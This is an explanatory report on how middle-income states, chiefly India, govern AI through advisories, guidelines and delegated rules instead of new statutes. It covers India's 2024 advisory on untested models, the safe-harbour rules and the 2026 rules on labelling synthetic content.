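# How middle-income states govern AI through guidance rather than new legislation

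## What governing AI by guidance means

Governing artificial intelligence (AI) by guidance means steering its use through government texts that carry no penalty of their own, such as guidelines, ethics codes and most official letters. Courts and regulators also apply older laws on data, banking, consumers or elections to AI, as they would to any other tool. The European Union instead adopted an AI Act in 2024 with its own prohibitions and fines. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam began with guidance, in large part because a ministry can write it quickly and revise it when the technology changes. Vietnam's legislature has since passed an AI law, and the other three countries are at different stages of considering one.

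### Who counts as middle-income

The World Bank sorts economies into income groups on 1 July each year by their gross national income (GNI) per head in the previous calendar year. GNI is everything a country's residents earn, at home and abroad. The Bank converts the figure into dollars by a method that smooths out short swings in exchange rates, and it adjusts the thresholds each year for inflation (World Bank, *Who moves up and why?*, 2026). From July 2026 to June 2027, lower-middle-income countries are those that had a GNI per head between $1,176 and $4,635 in 2025, and upper-middle-income countries are those that had one between $4,636 and $14,375 (Our World in Data, *World Bank income groups*, 2026). Countries below these bands are low-income, and countries above them are high-income.

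The World Bank classes India as lower-middle-income and Indonesia and Brazil as upper-middle-income. None of the three was among the six countries that changed class in July 2026. Vietnam rose from lower-middle to upper-middle that month, after its exports grew by more than 15 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, and the Philippines moved up at the same time. *The World Bank has elevated Vietnam and the Philippines to upper-middle-income status* (Ang, 2026) puts 2025 income per head at $4,970 in Vietnam, $334 above the threshold, and $4,850 in the Philippines. Malaysia has been upper-middle-income for 37 years.

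The middle-income class is convenient for choosing cases but explains little about them. Its two bands together cover incomes from $1,176 to $14,375 per person, a twelvefold range, and the World Bank draws them mainly to help decide which countries may borrow on easy terms. The bands don't measure a country's courts or regulators, and they don't predict which countries legislate. Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026, four months before the country left the lower-middle band, while Brazil, which was already in the upper-middle band, still has no AI law.

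### The ladder of instruments

Lawyers call texts such as guidelines and ethics codes soft law, as opposed to hard law, which courts will enforce. The phrase comes from international law, where governments often agree on declarations that no court will enforce. One example is the AI Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich states, adopted in 2019. Brazil signed up to them without being a member.

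Within a single state, the line between soft law and binding law is blurred because soft law can gain force indirectly. A central bank that issues a guideline also licenses the banks it addresses, so they have a reason to comply. A judge deciding whether a firm took reasonable care may consider what the official guideline recommended. If a ministry copies the guideline into a software contract, the supplier must follow it or pay damages.

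The table lists the usual instruments from hardest to softest. The speeds are typical, and some cases are faster or slower.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Who can challenge it | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Yes, everyone within its scope | Affected people and certain public bodies, normally only for conflict with the constitution | Usually years |
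| Government or presidential regulation (a delegated rule) | The cabinet or the president, under a power from a statute or the constitution | Yes, within the limits of that power | Affected people, also on the ground that it goes beyond the power | Months |
| Ministerial or regulator's regulation (a delegated rule) | A minister or a sector regulator, such as a central bank | Yes, within its field | The same people, on the same grounds | Weeks to months |
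| Circular | A ministry or regulator, as a letter to officials or firms | Often the ministry's own officials; outsiders only if a statute gives it force | Outsiders seldom can, until an official acts on it | Days |
| Advisory (India) | A ministry, as a notice of how it reads existing law | No; only the law behind it binds | A firm that disputes the reading, usually once the ministry acts on it | Days |
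| Guideline | A ministry, a regulator or a committee it appoints | No | Hardly anyone, as there is no order to annul | Days to months |
| Voluntary code | An industry body or a group of firms, sometimes with a ministry | Only those who sign, and mostly as a promise | The members, among themselves | Whenever the members agree |

Indonesia shows that a statute can be far off even when legislators want one. On 17 November 2026 Commission I, the parliamentary committee that handles communications, asked for an AI bill to be added to the 2027 national legislative programme, the list of bills that parliament plans to take up. Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, reports that Bob Hasan, who chairs the body that draws up the list, replied that the bill could join the short-term list if its academic paper, the background study that goes with an Indonesian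 bill, already existed. Otherwise it would go on the medium-term list. Commission I was also still working on bills on cyber security and broadcasting.

Delegated rules can be made faster than statutes because they rely on powers already granted, but their reach is narrower. An Indonesian presidential regulation (*Perpres*), which ranks below a statute and a government regulation, can bind ministries and firms, but Indonesia's law on law-making reserves criminal penalties for statutes and regional by-laws. The Jakarta Post's September 2026 editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* calls executive orders and administrative decrees insufficient on their own for such a consequential technology. The limit on criminal penalties gives that view some legal support, since creating a new prison term for a harmful use of AI requires parliament to act.

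Delegated rules can also be slow. Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, reports that by late June 2026 Indonesia's communications ministry had sent two draft presidential regulations to the State Secretariat, the office that prepares papers for the president. One draft covers AI ethics and the other a national roadmap for 2026 to 2029. In September the president had still not signed them.

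The right to challenge a rule varies more between countries than the table shows. Indonesia's Constitutional Court hears challenges to statutes, and its Supreme Court hears challenges to the regulations below them. In India, the High Courts and the Supreme Court can strike down both, and rules under the Information Technology Act 2000 must also lie before Parliament for thirty days, during which the two Houses can agree to change them. Vietnamese courts cannot annul a statute or a government decree. That power lies with the National Assembly and its Standing Committee, so a firm that thinks an AI decree goes too far can petition but cannot sue to have it annulled.

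A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. The Vietnamese *thông tư*, translated as "circular", is a binding ministerial regulation and ranks one level higher than its English name suggests. The Reserve Bank of India also issues circulars that bind the banks it supervises, because the Banking Regulation Act gives it the power to direct them. In April 2019 the Supreme Court struck one down in *Dharani Sugars v Union of India*, ruling that its instructions on defaulting borrowers exceeded that power. A safer test is whether the document has a clause citing the issuer's legal power. If it has none, it is almost certainly guidance.

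An Indian advisory is the hardest of these texts to classify because a firm that ignores one breaks no rule but risks a court agreeing with how the ministry that issued it reads the underlying law. A guideline carries no such risk, yet it can take longer to produce. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, after a public consultation that drew more than 2,500 submissions (Philip, 2025, *Marking The Beginning*).

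Officials can change soft law easily, but this has a drawback for the people who receive it. A firm can challenge a regulator's fine in court, but if it has received only a circular and an unfriendly telephone call, it has very little to put in front of a judge, even if it changed its product as a result. Guidance is usually gentler than a statute, but officials can also use it to press firms without having to defend the pressure.

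### One misled customer under three kinds of rule

People who say that a country governs AI "without a law" may mean guidance with no legal force, binding rules that a regulator has made under an older statute, or ordinary enforcement of an older statute against someone who happened to use AI. A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A woman considering a $10,000 loan asks her bank's chatbot whether she could repay it early without a fee, and the chatbot answers that she could. She signs the contract and repays the loan after a year, and the bank charges her a 3 per cent fee of $300, as the small print allows.

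**Guidance only.** The central bank has published an AI guideline, and no other rule covers the matter. Its recommendations resemble those that Philip describes in India's guidelines: a firm that deploys an AI system should check that it suits the purpose, put safeguards in place, monitor the results and give users a way to complain. The customer's bank did none of this. Nobody can fine it for that, and the customer cannot sue on the guideline, though she can write to the bank. The central bank can call in the managers, ask them to fix the chatbot and perhaps inspect the bank more closely next time. The customer gets her $300 back only if the bank chooses to return it. Philip doubts that voluntary compliance and self-assessment will work well without stricter enforcement. The example gives a reason to agree, because a rival bank that paid to test its chatbot has a cost that this one avoided.

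**Binding rules under an older statute.** Now the country also has a 1995 banking act that lets the central bank make rules on how banks treat their customers. In 2026 the central bank uses that power to require that answers about fees match the contract, whether a clerk or a machine gives them, that banks keep chat logs for five years, and that they refund a misinformed customer within thirty days. The legislature has passed nothing new and the act does not mention AI, yet the rule binds every bank in the country. The customer gets her $300, and the central bank can also fine the bank. But the bank can argue in court that authority over the treatment of customers does not extend to the design of software. If the judges agree, the rule becomes void for every bank, as the Reserve Bank's circular did in 2019.

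**Plain enforcement of an older statute.** Here officials have written nothing about AI, but a consumer protection act forbids traders to mislead people about prices. The customer sues, or a consumer agency sues for her, and the court decides whether the bank misled her. The bank will probably blame the chatbot or the company that supplied it. Air Canada tried a version of this defence in a real case much like the invented one. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal applied the ordinary law on careless misstatements and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In Brazil the customer's case might be easier still, because the Consumer Defence Code of 1990 makes sufficiently precise information from a supplier part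 of the contract that follows.

Plain enforcement has limits, as the $300 case shows. It comes after the harm and deals with one complaint at a time, so other customers who got the same wrong answer may never find out. The bank had no obligation to keep the chat log, so the woman may need a screenshot to prove what the chatbot told her. Philip adds that legislators wrote many existing statutes without modern AI in mind, and that as systems act more autonomously, it becomes harder to establish what caused a harm and who should have foreseen it. These questions are easy in the bank's case because the bank put the chatbot on its own website. They would be harder if the customer had sent her own AI agent to negotiate the loan and the two programs had misinterpreted each other's messages.

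In practice, states mix the three. India's guidelines create no new offences or penalties, as Philip notes, and leave the consequences to data protection, criminal and consumer law. This separation matters when officials judge their own record. In July 2026 India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that existing laws had dealt with the first AI problems but that the country might need a dedicated AI law as the risks changed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). His claim is about older statutes and the rules under them, so it could be true even if the guidelines changed no firm's conduct.

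A new AI statute does not necessarily end the mixture of law and guidance, since it may be a framework law that sets principles and leaves most of the detail to later delegated rules.

Each country's balance between guidance and legislation was still shifting in December 2026. India has guidelines and no AI statute. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 23 October that AI's risks now warrant a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He had promised a consultation paper for early November, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was still overdue on 6 December. Indonesia has an ethics circular, two draft presidential regulations that were unsigned in September, and a request in parliament for a bill. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December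 2024, but the bill was still stalled in the Chamber of Deputies in August 2026, and sector regulators have gone ahead under existing laws. Vietnam has had an AI statute in force since March 2026 and is adding the details by decree.

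## India's March 2024 advisory on untested AI models

On 1 March 2024 India's IT ministry, MeitY, told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. It dropped the demand two weeks later. No law or ministry rule changed in that time, so the episode is almost entirely about what an advisory can do by itself.

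### The deepfake notices of late 2023

The ministry had been writing to platforms about AI-made content since the previous autumn. On 7 November 2023 it advised the largest social media companies to identify misinformation and deepfakes and to remove them within 36 hours of a report from a user or the government. Nagaland Tribune's *Centre issues advisory to social media companies to identify misinformation and deepfakes* (2023) reports that companies that failed to do so risked losing their legal protection for what users post. Later that month Prime Minister Narendra Modi publicly warned about the dangers of deepfakes, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced plans for deepfake regulations.

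No draft had appeared by 26 December, when the ministry wrote again, this time to all "intermediaries". The term is used in Indian law for services that carry other people's content. The ministry told them to bring their terms of use into line with the existing list of prohibited content and to remind users of that list. JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) noted that the ministry did not share the full text. In a February 2024 answer to the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the aim was "100% compliance".

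Both notices mostly restated duties that platforms already had. In late February 2024, a user posted a screenshot in which Google's Gemini chatbot, asked whether Modi was a fascist, replied that some experts described his policies that way. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the answer broke the rules for intermediaries and several provisions of the criminal code. Google said that Gemini might not always be reliable on politics and current events. The law firm JSA, in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), treats this dispute as the trigger for the notice of 1 March, which also came weeks before a general election.

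### What the ministry wrote, and what it took back

MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) is a letter signed by the head of the ministry's cyber law group and addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms". It mixes advice with commands. The ministry "advised" firms to comply and "requested" that they do so with immediate effect, but it also wrote that offering an unreliable model "must" have the "explicit permission of the Government of India". It warned of prosecution for breaches of the Information Technology Act (IT Act) and its rules, and asked every intermediary to report within 15 days on the action it had taken.

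Those reports were due on 16 March. On the evening of Friday 15 March, the ministry issued a replacement. According to the newspaper Udayavani, the ministry said the replacement was "in suppression of" the earlier letter, presumably meaning "in supersession of".

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Required before offering under-tested or unreliable models to users in India | Dropped |
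| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Warning about unreliable output | A label, with a consent pop-up as an option | Kept, with a pop-up or an equivalent |
| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share content that breaks the intermediary rules or the IT Act | Kept, and extended to content that breaks any other law |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the integrity of elections | Kept |
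| Synthetic content | A permanent label or metadata that identifies it as synthetic or traces its maker | Kept, and extended to whoever later alters it |

The letter of 1 March was already addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms", and Chandrasekhar narrowed it to large platforms afterwards on social media. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* is therefore only half right when it also reads the replacement as widening the audience from large platforms to all platforms. The ministry seems to have had big firms in mind both times, since it reportedly sent the replacement to eight large platforms, according to Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight*.

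### How safe harbour works in India

The threat behind all these letters is the loss of protection under section 79 of the IT Act. Section 79(1) protects an intermediary from liability for third-party information that it hosts or transmits. If a user posts a forged video of a butcher selling rotten meat and the butcher sues the platform for defamation, the platform can use this protection to ask the court to drop it from the case.

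To qualify for protection under section 79(2), the platform must either only provide access to a communication system, or show that it did not start the transmission, choose who received it, or select or modify its contents. Either way, it must also observe due diligence and follow the guidelines that the central government prescribes. Under section 79(3), it loses the protection if it took part in the unlawful act, or if it has actual knowledge of the material and fails to remove it quickly. The Supreme Court held in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015) that actual knowledge here means a court order or a government notification, so a private complaint is not enough.

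The government spelled out due diligence in the intermediary rules of 2021, which it made under section 87 of the Act. Rule 3 requires an intermediary to publish a list of prohibited content, including obscenity, impersonation and misinformation, and to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting it. The intermediary must also remind users at least once a year that it can close their accounts for posting such content. Under Rule 7, an intermediary that does not follow the rules cannot rely on section 79(1).

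Losing safe harbour exposes a platform to liability for what its users post, but carries no fine in itself. Someone suing over a video would still have to prove defamation, and the platform may well win. The risk is greatest for large platforms, because a service with hundreds of millions of users can't check every post and could face a suit or a prosecution over any of them. The ministry told the Parliament of India that platforms ignoring the December 2023 advisory would lose the exemption automatically. That is an overstatement, because losing the exemption has consequences only once somebody sues or prosecutes, and a court then decides whether it applies.

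An advisory is not part of this chain. The Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules, which the government must publish and lay before Parliament. A letter from the cyber law group meets neither condition. A platform that ignored the letter of 1 March but followed Rule 3 should therefore have kept its safe harbour. Ignoring the 15 March text was riskier because, as the lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024) notes in *Analysis*, much of it explains how the ministry reads Rule 3, and a court might agree with that reading.

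### Whether the rules could support a permission requirement

The ministry's best argument would rest on the phrase "reasonable efforts". A platform that offers an unchecked chatbot to millions of people just before an election has arguably not made a reasonable effort to keep unlawful content off its service. This is decent support for requiring testing and labelling, but not for requiring government permission, because an official's approval doesn't make a model safer unless the official has some way to examine it. Section 79 also only sets the terms on which a firm can defend itself over existing content, and doesn't let a ministry decide which products may launch.

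Tripathy calls the permission clause arguably an overreach because the ministry was trying to set up AI licensing without any provision in the Act that empowered it to do so. Neither notice cites a specific section or rule as its source of power. The Quint also doubted the letter's legality because it went beyond the Act, the same defect that invalidated the Reserve Bank's circular in *Dharani Sugars*.

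Tripathy points out that India also had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory for establishing that a model was adequately tested, and that the most widely used AI tools all make errors. Read literally, the advisory therefore required permission for every chatbot on the market. She compares it with the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to disclose safety test results to the government but did not create a licence. The US government could at least cite a statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, for that requirement.

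No court ruled on the clause before the ministry withdrew it. In September 2024, the Bombay High Court addressed a related overreach in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India*, striking down a 2023 amendment to the intermediary rules that relied on a government fact-check unit to identify false information about the government's business. That amendment was a formally published rule, so the advisory, which was only a letter, would have had a weaker legal footing.

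### Is a model developer an intermediary?

The IT Act defines an intermediary as a person who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record "on behalf of another person", or provides a service with respect to that record. The definition, which Amnesty International (2026) quotes in full, names telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes, and it clearly covers video-sharing sites.

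Gemini's answer about Modi was not third-party information, because Google's model composed it in reply to a user's question. A chatbot is arguably still an intermediary, since it provides a service with respect to the user's prompt, but its provider would struggle to claim safe harbour for its answers. Section 79(2) in effect excludes services that select or modify the information, and generating text consists almost entirely of doing so. If this reading is correct, the ministry threatened Google with the loss of a protection that never covered Gemini. Google would be in a worse position, though, because it would be responsible for Gemini's statements under ordinary defamation and criminal law.

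Lawyers disagreed on this in 2024. Tripathy regards a developer that serves the public directly, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, as an intermediary. She thinks the rules do not cover a developer that only supplies a model to other firms, but she expects platforms to pass the duties on to it through contracts that demand audits, warranties and compensation if something goes wrong. The media-law blog IPRMENTLAW asked whether a platform lets a user "upload" unlawful content when the user types it into a chatbot.

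The government has left open whether chatbots count as intermediaries. On 29 July 2026 an MP asked about this, and whether separate guidelines would distinguish systems that give access to other people's content from systems that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, answered that it depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

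### The ministry's defence and its critics

Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling* reported on 2 March that the minister, Chandrasekhar, had defended the advisory by saying "Nobody can escape accountability by apologising later". He urged platforms to tell users when a model was still on trial and get their consent first. On 4 March he wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission and that start-ups did not. He described permission, labels and consent as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. However, no provision of the IT Act shields a firm from a suit on the ground that the ministry approved its model.

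JSA records that Chandrasekhar and Vaishnaw also said the advisory was not binding. This answered the legal objection but made the letter hard to understand, since firms can normally ignore advice without permission. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that the clarifications came from a minister's personal account on X. Tripathy thinks such posts show what the government intends but have no statutory effect, and she advised intermediaries of every size to heed the replacement advisory.

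Start-ups were the first and loudest to object. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the letter a "bad move by India". *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory*, from the technology community Hasgeek, collected complaints from developers, founders and lawyers, and the most telling are practical. The ministry had not named an office to take applications, and firms that never received the letter could not tell whether they had to report to the ministry. Hasgeek's contributors also feared that a permission system would let large companies dominate the market, since they could withstand the wait for an answer.

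Sinha (2024), in *The many questions about India's new AI advisory* for Tech Policy Press, called the letter a "rushed foray into AI regulation". Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the quick withdrawal as evidence of an agile government. But the ministry could issue the demand and withdraw it within two weeks because nothing obliged it to consult anyone. A short consultation would probably have turned up most of Hasgeek's list.

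The 15 March text also left some requirements unclear. JSA complained that firms still had no definition of "unreliable" and no accepted form of label. IPRMENTLAW questioned whether ChatGPT's existing notice beneath its text box, which warned of possible mistakes, would count as equivalent to a pop-up.

### What firms did

Compliance with the advisory is hard to measure. Disclaimers were common on chatbots before March 2024, so their presence afterwards is weak evidence of compliance. Google said on 12 March that it had begun restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India, but it had announced a similar policy for the American election in December 2023. The advisory may have sped up the change, but it was not the only cause.

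The ministry does not appear to have published any record of who complied, and it cancelled the reports, the obvious source for one, a day before they were due. In November 2024 it had to account for its work on deepfakes to the Delhi High Court, in *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024). The part of its status report that the judges reproduced lists two research projects on detecting fakes, a prototype tool called FakeCheck and three committees, one of them formed the day before the hearing, but contains no figures on how platforms responded to the advisories.

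Caution best explains firms' behaviour. Mondaq's *From safe harbour to command-and-control* describes platforms that followed advisories in these years as managing risk, because no provision made compliance a condition of safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) adds that a platform could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence.

### The attempt to make advisories binding

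In March 2026 the ministry proposed to close that gap. Its draft Rule 3(4) would make compliance with its advisories, clarifications and guidelines part of the due diligence that section 79 requires. Khaitan & Co (2026), a law firm, notes that each one would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and scope, and be consistent with the IT Act. The letter of 1 March 2024 would have failed the requirement on legal basis, and quite possibly the one on consistency with the Act.

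The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, argued in a post reported by ThePrint that the Act's rule-making powers do not support binding advisories. Human Rights Watch objected in *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) that ministry notices would replace a court order or government notification. As of 22 August 2026, the clause was still a proposal, though an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring it into force separately from the rest of the draft (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

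Section 79 may also change. In November 2026 the government was considering whether to make platforms liable for content that their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). Meanwhile, the ministry has continued to issue advisories. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that a new one calls on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected.

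## India's 2025 guidelines and the 2026 move towards a law

MeitY wrote its advisories in days, but the government took about two years to write its general policy on AI. In 2023 it set up an advisory group on AI under Ajay Kumar Sood, its Principal Scientific Adviser. The group passed the question of governance to a subcommittee whose members included Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the software-industry think tank iSPIRT. MeitY put the subcommittee's draft out for comment in January 2025, and in July it appointed a committee under Ravindran to review the comments and write the final version.

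MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, released on 5 November 2025, names eleven people who worked on that committee. Most were officials or government advisers, one was a partner in a law firm, and none represented a consumer or digital-rights group. The 2,500 or so submissions came from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. The committee did not set out what contributors had asked for, so it is hard to tell which submissions changed the text.

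Accounts differ on how much changed between the January draft report and the November guidelines. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the guidelines as a way to put the January report into operation. This is accurate for the institutions, since the draft had already proposed a coordinating body across ministries and a database of AI incidents. A news report, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), calls the text a significantly changed revision, which fits the principles better. The draft's eight principles included "do no harm" and one on privacy and security. The November text has seven, which omit both and include "Innovation over Restraint".

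### Seven principles from the Reserve Bank

Ravindran's committee calls its principles *sutras*, a Sanskrit word for short rules. In August 2025 a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published seven sutras for the financial sector in its Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI, known as the FREE-AI report. Ravindran's committee adapted them to apply to every sector.

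| Sutra | What the committee asks for |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | Trust in the technology, the firms that build it and the bodies that supervise it |
| People First | Humans keep final control over AI systems as far as possible |
| Innovation over Restraint | Responsible innovation comes before caution, other things being equal |
| Fairness and Equity | Developers test systems for bias, above all against marginalised communities |
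| Accountability | Responsibility that depends on a firm's function, the risk of harm and the care it owed |
| Understandable by Design | Explanations that users and regulators can follow, as far as is technically feasible |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Systems that detect anomalies and warn early, and smaller models that use fewer resources |

Only the third sutra ranks one aim above another, and only "all other things being equal". Because other things are seldom equal, a regulator could cite it for almost any decision. The committee gives regulators more specific advice, which is to put real and present harm first and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary. MeitY had demanded such an approval in March 2024.

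The sutras have stronger backing in banking than elsewhere because the Reserve Bank can turn any of the FREE-AI report's recommendations into a binding direction. The report recommended that each bank's board approve an AI policy and review it every year, that banks add AI-specific attacks to their security plans, and that they report AI failures through a tiered system. It also urged supervisors to tolerate a first or one-off error. Recruitment agencies and companies that sell general-purpose chatbots have no comparable regulator, so for them the same principles are only advice.

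### Why the committee saw no need for a statute

The committee's main legal claim is that India needs no separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws can deal with many of the risks. An annex matches harms to statutes. A deepfake that impersonates someone falls under the criminal code of 2023 and under the IT Act, which sets a prison term of up to three years for cheating by impersonation through a computer. The Consumer Protection Act covers misleading advertisements for AI services, and the securities statute covers trading algorithms that manipulate the market.

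Some of the matches are weaker. The committee points to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act to cover the use of personal data to train models without consent. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but it was not yet in force when the guidelines came out. The government issued the Act's rules later in the same month as the guidelines and gave firms eighteen months to meet most of their duties. The annex lists statutes on disability, transgender people, wages, and crimes against the lowest castes and tribal communities to cover discrimination by hiring software. None of them clearly covers a private employer whose software marks down applicants with Muslim names, and India has no general statute against discrimination in private employment.

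The committee acknowledged other gaps. It wanted a review of the law that bans doctors from telling parents the sex of a foetus, because AI models that read scans could be misused to get around the ban. It also wanted Parliament to amend the IT Act to define the roles of those who develop, deploy and use AI. It thought the Act's legal immunity for platforms would probably not cover many systems that generate content themselves.

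The committee favoured some form of copyright exception for text and data mining (copying works in bulk to train a model), with protections for copyright holders. It left the details to a separate committee under the government's industry department. In December 2025 that second committee instead proposed a compulsory licence, which would let AI firms train on copyrighted works but require them to pay royalties.

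The committee thought existing statutes were enough for now, provided that officials enforced them promptly and Parliament amended them in places. But its action plan lists new laws for emerging risks among the long-term steps.

For everything in between, the committee relied on voluntary measures. Firms would publish transparency reports, open a channel for complaints and have auditors certify their systems. In return they might get government endorsement, technical help or access to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with some protection from legal action. Competitors, civil society and parliamentary committees were supposed to notice when firms did not keep their promises. Some of the measures could become mandatory later.

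The committee also recommended a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build legal requirements into software to make them difficult to break. Its example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a data-sharing system that India first used in finance. A digital token records a person's consent, and the data can be shared only as the token permits. Engineers could control the data used to train AI in the same way. The committee noted that privacy techniques of this kind can make a model perform worse, and that the system is of little use once training is over.

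### What the government has carried out

The committee sorted its recommendations into short-, medium- and long-term groups but gave no dates for most of them. By early December 2026 the government had made uneven progress.

| Recommendation | Planned for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI governance group across ministries | Short term | Running since April 2026 |
| An expert committee to advise it | Short term | Running since April 2026 |
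| More data and computing power | Short term | Datasets on the state platform AIKosh rose from 1,500 in August 2025 to over 9,500 in February 2026; subsidised AI chips stayed at about 38,000 |
| A risk framework for India and a master circular on existing law | Short term | Apparently unpublished |
| A national database of AI incidents | Groundwork in the short term | Apparently not running |
| Standards for identifying AI-made content | Medium term | Binding labelling rules since February 2026 |
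| Amendments to close gaps in existing law | Medium term | The IT Act still does not define AI developers or deployers |
| New laws for emerging risks | Long term | The minister has promised a consultation paper, which is late |

The February figures come from PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary the government's press office published on 15 February for the AI summit in New Delhi. It still listed the governance group, the risk framework and the incident database as recommendations. The committee had also suggested that MeitY publish a timetable for complying with the voluntary measures within nine to twelve months, or by November 2026 at the latest. That does not seem to have happened either.

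The government formed the governance group on 13 April 2026, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, which calls it India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. The government changed the committee's proposed name to the AI Governance and Economic Group and made the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, its chair, as PTI's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported. Ravindran's committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair. On 18 April, News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) announced the expert committee, which MeitY's top civil servant chairs.

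Both chairs therefore belong to the ministry that also runs the IndiaAI Mission, the state programme to build an Indian AI industry. A scientific adviser would have had less of a stake in that programme. The new group also has no enforcement powers. It coordinates the sector regulators, which keep their own roles, according to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*.

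### Binding rules on synthetic content

MeitY did not wait for these bodies before acting on deepfakes. The committee had called for immediate action but recommended that a panel of experts develop standards while the governance group reviewed the existing rules. The ministry had already published draft rules in October 2025, a couple of weeks before the guidelines appeared, according to Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). It issued the final version on 10 February 2026, and the rules took effect ten days later.

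The 2026 amendment rules are binding delegated rules. Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) reports that MeitY made them under section 87 of the IT Act, which is also the legal basis for the 2021 intermediary rules they amend.

The amendments define "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material, created or altered by computer, that depicts a person or event in a way people would probably take for genuine. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) lists the main exclusions: routine editing, changes that improve accessibility, and educational or design work done in good faith. Brightening a wedding photograph or adding subtitles to a film therefore creates no duty, but faking a realistic video of a chief minister resigning does.

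Sources conflict on whether the labelling requirement covers written text. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *India's 2026 IT Rules Amendment* (2026) includes AI-generated text, but the definition in the rules covers only audio, visual and audio-visual information. Under that definition, Gemini's written answer about Narendra Modi, which set off the 2024 dispute, would not need a label today, although the general ban on unlawful content would still apply.

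A service that lets people make synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata that identifies where it came from. The largest social media platforms must also ask users whether a post is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. MeitY dropped the October draft's requirement that the label cover at least a tenth of the image. By July 2026 it had proposed a new requirement, which The Pioneer reports would keep labels visible for the whole length of a video. This would address a weakness of labels shown only in the first seconds, which are lost when somebody cuts a clip from the middle.

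The other big change is that platforms must now remove unlawful content within three hours of an official notice, down from 36, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). The deadline runs from a court order or a notice from a competent authority. The explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) says the shorter deadlines cover all content, whether or not AI made it. For some user complaints, such as those about intimate images, the limit is two hours.

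A three-hour deadline leaves little time for a lawyer to read a notice that arrives at night. A platform may lose its safe harbour if it keeps up an unlawful video, but it loses only one post if it removes a lawful one by mistake. Most platforms will probably remove posts before checking whether they are unlawful, and some users will lose lawful posts as a result. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that intermediaries have wider duties to detect and block illegal content on their own initiative, which also encourages them to remove too much.

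MeitY had already asked for labels in both versions of its March 2024 advisory, but only by letter. Since 20 February 2026, the rules have required them, and a platform that does not comply can no longer claim safe harbour. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026) reports that platforms must also now remind users every three months of the consequences of breaking their terms, up from once a year under the 2021 rules.

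The rules set no fines of their own, however, so their force depends on whether a firm has a safe harbour to lose. A video-sharing site clearly has one, but an image generator, like a chatbot, may never have had one. The company whose tool makes a fake may therefore have less to fear from the rules than the platform that hosts it.

The rules also omit most of what the guidelines cover. They do not address software that scores loan applicants or sorts job candidates. For such software, firms in 2026 are still subject only to older statutes and, in some industries, to a sector regulator.

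### The argument over light rules

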